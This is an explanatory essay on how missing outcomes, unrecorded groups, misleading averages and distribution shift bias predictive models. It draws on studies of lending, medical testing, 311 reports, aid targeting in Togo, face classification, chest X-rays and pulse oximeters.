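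The proof places no restrictions on why outcomes are missing. But it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of correct classifications and fairness by how similar the groups' selection rates are. It also requires some recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of person, so it doesn't cover types whom the organization always rejects. The method gives a worst-case comparison, and exact estimates still require data that are missing at random, with overlap. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real data, so it is unclear how often its answers will be conclusive.

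### Accepting some cases at random

A lender can also obtain some of the missing outcomes by approving a few applicants it would normally reject. Suppose it randomly approves 40 of the 400 rejected applicants, and 12 of them default. Each of the 40 represents 10 rejected applicants, so adding the 60 defaults among approved applicants gives an estimate of 60 + 12 × 10 = 180 defaults among all 1,000 applicants, or 18%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 24%, but this range is much narrower than the 6% to 46% possible without the sample.

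When a lender approves applicants at random, the labels are missing at random by design, because the lender knows each applicant's chance of approval. The lender doesn't have to assume anything about the loan officers' reasons or expertise. Britain's benefits department does something similar when officials review a random sample of requests that its fraud model rates as low-risk.

Exploring leads to 12 bad loans in this example, and a lender that keeps exploring must weigh such losses against what it learns. Chen and colleagues cite research on how to balance the two over time. In other settings, exploring can do much more harm. A court could not easily justify releasing a random sample of murder suspects, and the definitive test for a blocked artery carries a risk of stroke. Organizations can limit the harm by randomizing only borderline cases, but they will then learn mainly about borderline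 cases.

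## How do missing data hide the people most affected?

Many datasets don't show that anything is missing, whereas a bank at least knows which applicants it rejected. A hospital's records may list an untested patient as healthy, and a city's complaint log looks the same whether a street has no fallen trees or has some that nobody reports. People in great need can be the least likely to see a doctor, call the city or own a phone, so a dataset may make them look better off than they are or leave them out.

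### Patients whom nobody tested

Many medical models predict a diagnosis that depends on a laboratory test. Doctors test only some patients, and developers often label the rest as healthy. Training on tested patients alone would avoid these false labels, but it could discard most of the data and would bring back the problem of selective labels.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Doctors test half of the ill people in group A and a quarter of those in group B, and the test is always right. The records then contain 50 cases in group A (5%) and 25 in group B (2.5%), although the true rate is 10% in both. A model that predicts these records accurately will give group B half the average risk of group A. It will also look well calibrated in each group, because the evaluation data have the same gaps. If doctors use the scores to decide whom to test, they may test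 even fewer people in group B, and the next records will contain even fewer cases there.

The model can only make this mistake if its inputs differ between the groups. If the groups are alike in every input, it will give both an average risk of 3.75%, which is too low, but equally so for both. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) shows when unequal testing makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. It distinguishes *disparate censorship*, in which doctors test two groups at different rates, from *undertesting*, in which they test people with the same risk from the two groups at different rates. If group B is sicker than group A, equal testing rates can conceal undertesting of group B.

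Chang and colleagues simulated two groups in which patients with the same characteristics had the same risk, but one group had more high-risk patients. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gap in AUC between the groups grew as they missed more of that group's cases. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap stayed at or below 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of its cases. But a small gap in AUC does not mean that the predicted risks are right, or that the missed patients came to no harm.

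A gap can also appear when an illness looks different in different groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If doctors choose whom to test based on symptoms typical of men, they will miss high-risk women as well as borderline cases, and the model will learn the wrong warning signs for women.

Measured differences in testing are much smaller than those in the example of groups A and B. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and white patients in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients received a complete blood count. After the researchers matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and a nurse's rating of urgency, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%. For blood cultures, which help diagnose serious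 infections, the matched figures were 10.3% and 9.5%. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, this difference would lower recorded infections among Black patients by about 8%.

A larger share of Black patients than white patients, however, received a troponin test, which checks for heart damage (19.3% compared with 17.2%). Results in Ann Arbor were similar. The study can't show whether the hospitals tested one group too little or the other too much.

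Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a way to correct for unequal testing:

1. Train a model on the tested patients to estimate the risk of illness.
2. Train another model on all patients to estimate each one's chance of receiving a test, using the patient's group as an input.
3. Replace the "healthy" label of each untested patient with the estimated risk of illness.
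4. Retrain the illness model on everyone, adding a penalty when the risk of illness multiplied by the chance of a test disagrees with the recorded result. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The penalty lowers an untested patient's estimated risk if doctors usually test similar patients. If they rarely do, the missing result means little and the estimate hardly changes. The method can't learn anything about patients whom doctors never test. It also assumes that the inputs include every cause of the illness, and that among patients with the same inputs, group membership affects testing but not illness. These assumptions exclude the example of heart attacks that look different in women.

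In the main simulation, doctors tested one group twice as often as the other, although illness was half as common in it. A model that treated untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657, while the new method reached 0.787. Training only on tested patients did better still, at 0.815. The new method's advantage was fairness. At the same false positive rate, the share of ill patients it found differed between the groups by about 3 percentage points on average, the smallest median gap of any method compared.

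Chang and Wiens also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so they treated the recorded diagnoses as the truth and hid some of them to imitate biased testing. Their method reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three other methods had smaller gaps between Black and white patients, though one of them predicted worse than guessing. Chang and Wiens simulated the testing bias in both experiments, so it is uncertain how well their method would correct the bias of real doctors.

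### Problems that nobody reports

New Yorkers can report potholes, rats and fallen trees to the city's 311 service, which receives over 3 million reports a year. A neighborhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may rarely call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate these explanations using repeat reports of the same problem. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and the frequency of later reports shows how readily people in that area report such things:

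reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days between the first report and the inspection.

Suppose ten fallen trees wait a combined 100 days between their first report and inspection, and people report them 20 more times in that period, or 0.2 times per day for each tree. If people report at a steady rate, we should expect the first report about 5 days after a tree falls, even though nobody recorded when it fell.

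The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waits 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots or sidewalks, the estimates were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents, and population density did not explain these patterns. The individual associations were modest, however. For example, a white share one standard deviation higher was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher.

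Slow reporting was only part of the delay in repairs. The most dangerous problems took about 2 days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so encouraging more reports there would not address the main cause of the delay.

The method relies on several people noticing the same problem independently, so it works poorly for bed bugs in an apartment. It also gets no data from places where nobody ever calls. Inspections can fill some of these gaps. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspection ratings, leaving out inspections that reports had triggered.

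| Model trained on | Correlation with later reports | Correlation with inspection ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Reports and inspections | 0.24 | 0.53 |

A city that judged the models by how well they predicted reports would choose the one that gives far less information about the condition of its streets. Much of the improvement in the second row comes from the inspections. Adding reports helped mainly when inspections were scarce and reports were a reasonable guide to conditions, as they were for rats. The city also had usable ratings for only 5 of the 139 types of problem. The model assumes that people report the other types in roughly the same way as those five.

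Neighboring areas tend to flood together, so an area with no reports has probably flooded too if the areas around it reported flooding. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) used this pattern to correct for missing reports after storms in New York. The model predicted future reports more accurately than the alternatives, and inspections based on it would have served non-white and lower-income residents more equitably.

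### People outside the data

When the pandemic began in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no register of incomes. It started Novissi, a program that registered and paid people by mobile phone. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped extend it to the country's 100 poorest cantons, or small districts. They surveyed phone users about living standards, trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use, and used it to choose the poorest subscribers.

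People without phones were missing from these data. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 65% of people interviewed owned a phone and 85% lived in a household that had one. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women owned one. Households that gave the interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for those that did not. Some households that gave no number may have had a phone, but the difference suggests that the missing people were poorer.

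The program had enough money for 29% of registered people in the eligible areas, so the researchers calculated what share of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They also simulated a national program.

| Method | Poor people missed, rural program | Poor people missed, simulated national program |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
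| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, the program's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| People in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Household assets and demographics | not available | 37% |

Phone records did better than every feasible alternative in the rural program. The method in the last row would have missed fewer people nationally, but it needed a household register, which Togo did not have. In the national simulation, paying agricultural workers did slightly better than using phone records.

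All of these figures describe people with phones. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they checked only households with phone records, so the finding does not cover women who had no phone. Choosing districts or occupations instead would not have reached people without phones either, because Novissi paid everyone by phone. Reaching them would have required another way to register and pay them. Many people with phones also missed out for reasons unrelated to the model. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of attempted registrations failed.

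Hospital records can leave out healthy people, who need little care, as well as sick people who can't get it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select mostly sick ones.

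### Bounding the effect of missing people

Developers can sometimes estimate how much worse a model might perform on the people its data underrepresent. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) proposes a way to do this with the original dataset and limited information about the wider population. Developers must know how at least one characteristic that affects who enters the dataset, such as income, is distributed in the population. For other characteristics, they need only averages and variances.

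Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of low-income patients and 5% of others. If low-income patients make up 10% of the dataset, the overall error rate is 6.5%. If they make up 40% of the population, reweighting the dataset to match gives an error rate of 40% × 20% + 60% × 5% = 11%.

Now suppose that disability also affects who enters the dataset, but nobody knows how many people in each income group are disabled. In the dataset, the error rate is 30% for disabled people with low incomes and 8% for other disabled people, both higher than for people without disabilities. The method assumes the worst case, in which everyone has the higher error rate for their income group. The bound is then 40% × 30% + 60% × 8% = 16.8%. (With several kinds of error, it assumes the worst for each kind separately, which can push the bound higher.)

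Liu and colleagues tested their upper bound on model error by simulating biased selection from All of Us, a large American health study. The bound was at least as high as the true error, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best alternative. They also trained models on records from one Boston hospital and applied them to All of Us participants. The bound was close to the true error in the two tasks where they could check it.

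The guarantee depends on identifying every characteristic that affects selection, which the method does partly by an educated guess. It also requires overlap between the dataset and the population, so it can't cover people who are absent from the data, like Togolese without phones in a dataset of phone records. With small samples or very strong selection, the result can be too low. The guarantee limits only the average error, so a small group could still fare much worse.

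### People whose group nobody recorded

A dataset can include everyone affected and record their outcomes correctly but still hide unequal treatment if it leaves out which group each person belongs to. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to an agency, which approves 600 of them without recording their groups. The agency's totals would be the same whether it approved 60% of each group or all of group A and 20% of group B.

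Partial records create a milder version of the problem. Chang and colleagues' study of emergency departments excluded patients whose race was unknown. It also could not include Black or white Hispanic patients from the Boston hospital, which listed "Hispanic/Latino" as a separate race. Such exclusions are harmless only if the missing patients resemble the others in their group. An unconscious patient, for example, can't answer a question about race at registration and is probably sicker than most.

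Analysts sometimes infer race from surnames and neighborhood demographics, or sex from first names. Errors in these guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with approval rates of 80% and 60%, and the guesses are wrong for a random fifth of each group. The people labeled A then include 800 from group A and 200 from group B, with a combined approval rate of 76%. The rate for people labeled B is 64%, so the apparent gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20.

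Errors that depend on where people live can exaggerate the gap instead. Suppose the approval rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The guesses are right for everyone in group A but wrong for 200 of the 1,000 people in group B. Those 200 live in richer, mostly group A neighborhoods and have an 80% approval rate, while the other 800 have a rate of 55%. Counting the 200 in group A widens the apparent gap from 20 points to 25. An analyst who has only the guesses can't tell which error is larger. Asking a random sample of people for their group would help if most of them answer. Guessing also puts people at risk, because an organization that stores their inferred race or religion could later use it against them.

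### When a gap is informative

The absence of a laboratory test can reveal what a doctor thought, and so can the timing of a test, which Agniel and colleagues examined in a 2018 study. Hospitals usually collect routine blood samples early in the morning, so results are ready when doctors make their rounds. A test at another hour often means someone is worried. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day a doctor orders a test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does.

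This can mislead researchers who take the records at face value. In one example from the review, researchers attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar to the body clock. Later work found that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

Many models need a value for every input, so developers fill in the missing ones, a step called *imputation*. Using the overall average can hide how a group differs from everyone else. Suppose a blood marker averages 1.0 among the 900 people in group A and 2.0 among the 100 people in group B. Everyone in group A has a test result, but only 10 people in group B do, and their results also average 2.0. The average of all 910 results is about 1.01. Giving this value to the other 90 people lowers group B's average from 2.0 to about 1.1, which removes almost all of the difference between the groups.

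Using group B's own average would restore it in this example, but only because the records include the group and the tested people are typical. If doctors had tested only the sickest people in group B, the other values would be missing not at random, and the group's own average would be too high.

Developers can also include which values were missing as an input to the model. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors test more often as the disease worsens, and that the pattern of missing tests may carry clinical information. Its model fills in missing results but keeps some information about which tests patients received.

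Such information may not carry over to another hospital. Suppose one hospital orders a certain test only when doctors suspect an infection, and another orders it for everyone on admission. A model trained at the first hospital may learn that having the test signals danger, and will then overestimate the risk of nearly every patient at the second. Even at the first hospital, knowing whether a patient was tested is of little use for deciding whom to test, because it raises the scores of patients doctors already suspect are ill and lowers the scores of those whose illness nobody has noticed.

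## How can a good average conceal failure for one group?

A model can fail a group even when the dataset includes that group and records its outcomes correctly, and a developer who looks only at the overall score won't notice. Suppose 90% of cases come from group A, for which the model is right 98% of the time, and 10% come from group B, for which it is right 68% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

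0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%.

Overall accuracy can even rise while the model gets worse for group B. If an update raises accuracy to 99% in group A and lowers it to 60% in group B, overall accuracy rises to 95.1%.

Reporting group B's accuracy separately helps only if the test includes enough of its members. A random test of 500 cases contains about 50 from group B. The overall accuracy is then uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, but group B's 68% is uncertain by about 13, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes about 930 cases from group B. A random test would need about 9,300 cases to include that many, so seeking out extra members of the group is usually much cheaper.

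### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) took this approach with software that classifies faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another. The researchers therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used them to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the results for IBM.

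| Group | Share of test photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 12.1% |

Checking sex and skin type separately would have understated the problem, because the error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people. The average error rate also depends on the mix of faces. If the error rates for lighter and darker skin stayed the same, IBM's program would be wrong about only 6% of faces in a collection that was 86.2% lighter-skinned.

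The companies soon reduced these gaps. In a 2019 follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, and to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The follow-up reused the original photographs, so it is weaker evidence of how the systems perform on other faces.

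In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that recognize individual people, a different task from classifying faces as male or female, on about 18 million photographs. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of a large database, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so an algorithm can be accurate without large gaps between groups.

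### Combinations of groups

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for combinations of characteristics that put patients at particular risk. They trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). The average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86. They then calculated each group's underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled healthy.

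In the Boston collection, the only one that recorded ethnicity and insurance, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health, however, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. Small numbers may partly explain this exception, since the estimate for the oldest patients came from only 37 images.

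Combining patient attributes quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic categories and three types of insurance make 180 groups. The Boston test set had 36,421 images, but Native American patients accounted for only 0.29% of those with a recorded ethnicity, or about 100 images at most. If age and ethnicity were unrelated, about two of those images would show someone under 20.

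Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models were selectively calling patients in these groups healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. But the same pattern can appear when disease is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a faint shadow means disease in 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and a model calls patients ill if their risk exceeds 30%. If the model can tell age from the image, it will flag older patients with the shadow and clear younger ones. It will miss every younger patient whose only sign of disease is the shadow, even though its risk estimates are correct.

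The study's other results fit this explanation for age. When the model called a patient healthy, it was right more often for younger patients than for older ones, because fewer younger patients were ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal anyway, because a missed disease can delay care whatever the reason it was missed. Separate cut-offs for each group could achieve this, but they would create more false alarms in some groups and require knowing each patient's group.

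Newer models trained on both images and text have similar gaps. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes 2024 MIT research by Yang and colleagues, which showed that popular chest X-ray models had learned to infer race, sex and age and used them as shortcuts to a diagnosis. The researchers could reduce the resulting gaps between groups by changing how they trained the models, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Buyers may not know which patients' data a model was trained on, because fewer than 30% of authorized medical devices in one decade-long review disclosed the demographics of their training data.

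### Subtypes that nobody labeled

Some failures affect patients who share no recorded characteristic. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that detected collapsed lungs and other conditions in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

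About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. For these, the AUC was 0.94 and the positive predictive value was 90%. For those without a drain, the figures were 0.77 and 60%. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, so it did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. (The paper doesn't explain which X-rays it compared with each subtype. With one shared comparison group, an 80/20 mix would give an overall AUC of 0.91 instead of 0.87.)

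Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subtypes:

1. Experts list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data. A hip-fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. This method misses any subtype the experts don't think of.
2. An expert reviews the model's errors and looks for patterns, as with the chest drains. This takes less labeling, but the reviewer can overlook a pattern, especially a rare one.
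3. A clustering program groups similar images, and developers check whether any cluster has an unusually high error rate. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For degenerative joint disease, where another model did poorly, the clusters hardly differed.

Clustering can fail because it usually relies on the model's own representation of each image. Developers train models to ignore details that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as differences between scanners. The representation may therefore lack the information needed to find images the model misclassifies because of such details (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). Finding the subtype also matters for fixing the model, because common methods for improving performance in the worst-served group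 assume that developers know the groups or can approximate them (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

### False alarms

The more groups developers examine, the more likely they are to find one that does badly by chance. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for each of 20 groups, and developers test it on 50 different people from each. There is still a 54% chance that at least one group will score 88% or lower. Clustering makes such a chance result more likely, since the program may try many groupings before a developer picks the one with the most errors.

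Developers can check failures suspected from the first search on new cases. They can also require stronger evidence from each test. With 20 groups, replacing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance with 0.25% keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. But a stricter threshold makes real failures harder to detect, particularly in small groups. A suspected failure is also more credible if it has a plausible explanation. A doctor can see why a model might rely on chest drains, whereas poor results for left-handed patients born in March are probably a coincidence.

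### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates the blood's oxygen saturation by shining light through a fingertip. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from patients receiving extra oxygen. They looked at readings between 92% and 96%, which suggest no emergency. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), the true saturation was below 88% for 12% of these readings from Black patients at the University of Michigan, and for 4% of those from white patients. In a second group of hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

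Race is only a rough proxy for skin tone, so *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer. The study tested five inexpensive oximeter models that England's health service had given people to use at home during the pandemic. It compared 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units.

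At the same true oxygen saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. This difference mattered because the health service told people at home to seek help if their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings still above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light-skinned patients and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark-skinned patients, depending on the device. The devices also gave fewer false alarms for dark-skinned patients, so they were not less accurate for this group in every respect.

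Manufacturers usually report the root mean square error, a kind of average error that counts large errors more heavily. Martin and colleagues found that this measure had no clear relationship with skin tone. An invented example shows why. Suppose readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the averages are as follows.

| True saturation | Average reading, light skin | Average reading, dark skin |
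|---|---|---|
| 92% | 93% | 94.5% |
| 98% | 96.5% | 98% |

At a true saturation of 92%, the device reads above 94% for 31% of light-skinned patients and 60% of dark-skinned patients. But if 84% of measurements come from patients with a true saturation of 98%, the root mean square error is 2.5 points for light skin and 2.2 for dark skin. The overall error is lower for dark-skinned patients, even though the device misses more emergencies among them, because the upward bias corrects an error at the healthy levels where most measurements occur.

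The study's patients were critically ill, and poor circulation may have affected the readings. We also can't tell from the results how well the more expensive hospital devices work.

The current international standard requires tests on only 10 people and does not mention skin tone. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends testing at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and limiting how much the bias varies across skin tones. Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would still accept a variation of 1.5 points, about as large as the worst they found. In October 2026 the FDA made finalizing the guidance a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The manufacturer Medtronic has announced FDA clearance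 for an oximeter processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, but the announcement describes a design goal and is not evidence that the gap has closed.

### Does adding data help?

When a model serves a group badly, people commonly recommend collecting more data. Developers often have to get that data from another source, where patients and record-keeping may differ. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 records and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 training records from one hospital at a time and tested again. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst additions.

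| Added data | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but reduced accuracy for patients in the "other" category. Choosing sources with more patients from the target group, a higher share of them, or patients who were more similar did not reliably help. In one of the three types of model, however, all three strategies were associated with better accuracy for Black patients.

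Some of these swings are probably due to chance. A random test set of 400 patients at that hospital would include only about 21 from the "other" category, so a single patient could change the group's accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. The researchers repeated each test on five splits of the data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Picking the best and worst of a dozen noisy results also exaggerates the spread. The study gives better evidence that extra data may not help every group than of how much harm the extra data does.

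Accuracy did rise when the added data brought a group's predicted rate of the outcome closer to its true rate. This is partly arithmetic. If 20% of a group has the outcome and the model predicts it for 5%, at least 15% of the model's predictions for that group must be wrong. To choose data this way, developers need recorded outcomes for the group they are trying to help.

Tan and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models with 200 more records. This increased the gain for "other" patients from 6.1 to 8.7 points with the best data, but increased their loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points with the worst. They recommend combining recalibration with careful data selection. More diverse data can still be valuable. In the knee pain study, it helped the model account for more of the racial gap in pain.

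### Audits with biased labels

A subgroup audit relies on the recorded labels, so it can miss bias in them, as an audit of the health algorithm's cost predictions would have. Pulse oximeters can produce biased labels. Doctors often use them in sleep studies to count the breathing interruptions that define sleep apnea. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in airflow measurements for Black participants than for white participants.

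Suppose a clinic diagnoses moderate sleep apnea at 15 interruptions an hour, and a Black patient and a white patient each have 16. If the oximeter causes the clinic to miss 20% of the Black patient's interruptions but none of the white patient's, the clinic will count about 13 for the Black patient and diagnose mild apnea. A model trained on such diagnoses, however many there are, will learn to predict "mild" for similar patients, and those predictions will count as correct in the audit.

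The chest X-ray study may have this problem. Software extracted its labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also warn that doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups, so the reports may be biased too. If doctors missed more disease in Black patients, and the models missed those cases too, the true gap in underdiagnosis is larger than the measured one.

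Poor labels can also lower a model's performance on a disease subtype that no demographic audit would examine. In the X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, the original labels marked only 60% of degenerative joint disease cases as abnormal. Their model's AUC was 0.76 for these cases and 0.91 overall.

Researchers seem to discuss unrepresentative data more often than biased labels. In the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, data representation accounted for 38% of reported instances of bias, and labels and annotation for 19%. Label bias is easy to miss, however, so it may be underreported.

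To detect a suspected bias in one group's measurements, auditors need another measurement that the bias doesn't affect. Martin and colleagues had arterial blood samples, so they could show that oximeters missed low oxygen. A sleep clinic could compare its diagnoses with airflow measurements. Some outcomes need less checking. In a second dataset, Tan and colleagues predicted death in the hospital, which records are unlikely to miss more often for one group than for another.

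## Why do predictive models that test well fail when deployed?

Developers usually test a model on patient records set aside from its training data, so the test patients come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients. A good result shows how the model would do for similar patients. How well the result holds for other people, places and times is its *external validity*. Statisticians call a change in the data between training and use *distribution shift*.

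### A different population

A condition may be rarer where people use a model than where developers tested the model. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 80% and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of people who are not ill. The table shows its results for 1,000 people in each of two clinics.

| | Clinic where a fifth are ill | Clinic where one in fifty is ill |
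|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 20 |
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |

In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share ill) ÷ (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share healthy).

Doctors at the second clinic have to examine about seven flagged people to find one who is ill. They could not predict this from the AUC, because it doesn't depend on how common the illness is. A developer who tests a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people can therefore report excellent figures for a model whose alerts will mostly be false.

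Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the mix of patients, because some patients are harder to tell apart. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis warning model using data from 198,494 visits to a hospital group in the northeastern United States. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and the model could easily rank most of these patients below those with sepsis.

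A population can also change suddenly. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, 24 American hospitals canceled elective surgery and had 35% fewer patients, but daily alerts from their sepsis model rose by 43%, according to a Michigan Medicine article by Clarissa Piatek. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The remaining patients were sicker, so the model had not necessarily become less accurate. But nurses at the University of Michigan could not keep up with the alerts, and the hospital paused them.

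### Changed records

A model's inputs can change even when the patients do not. If a hospital switches from reporting blood sugar in milligrams per deciliter to millimoles per liter, a reading of 180 becomes 10. If nobody updates the model, it will score ordinary patients as if their blood sugar were dangerously low.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) studied intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that replaced its record-keeping software in 2008. Models trained on the older records became much worse at predicting deaths and long stays after the switch. Grouping equivalent measurements from the two systems under shared clinical concepts prevented much of the loss.

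Developers can miss the effects of changes over time if they randomly split records into training and test sets, because both sets then include every year. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones can reveal these effects, but only for changes that have already happened.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but is not reliably connected to the outcome. For example, chest drains helped a model recognize collapsed lungs that had already been treated.

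In 2020 many teams trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had few images of infected patients, so they often took these from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models this way in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). The models' AUC was close to 1 on held-out images from the same sources, but only about 0.7 on images from other hospitals.

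They then found that the lungs affected the predictions, but so did the letters that mark the left or right side, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. These details differ between hospitals, so a model could score well by recognizing which hospital an image came from.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital, the usual remedy, can fail. If both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that recognizes portable scans will do well at both and fail only at a hospital that uses the scanners differently.

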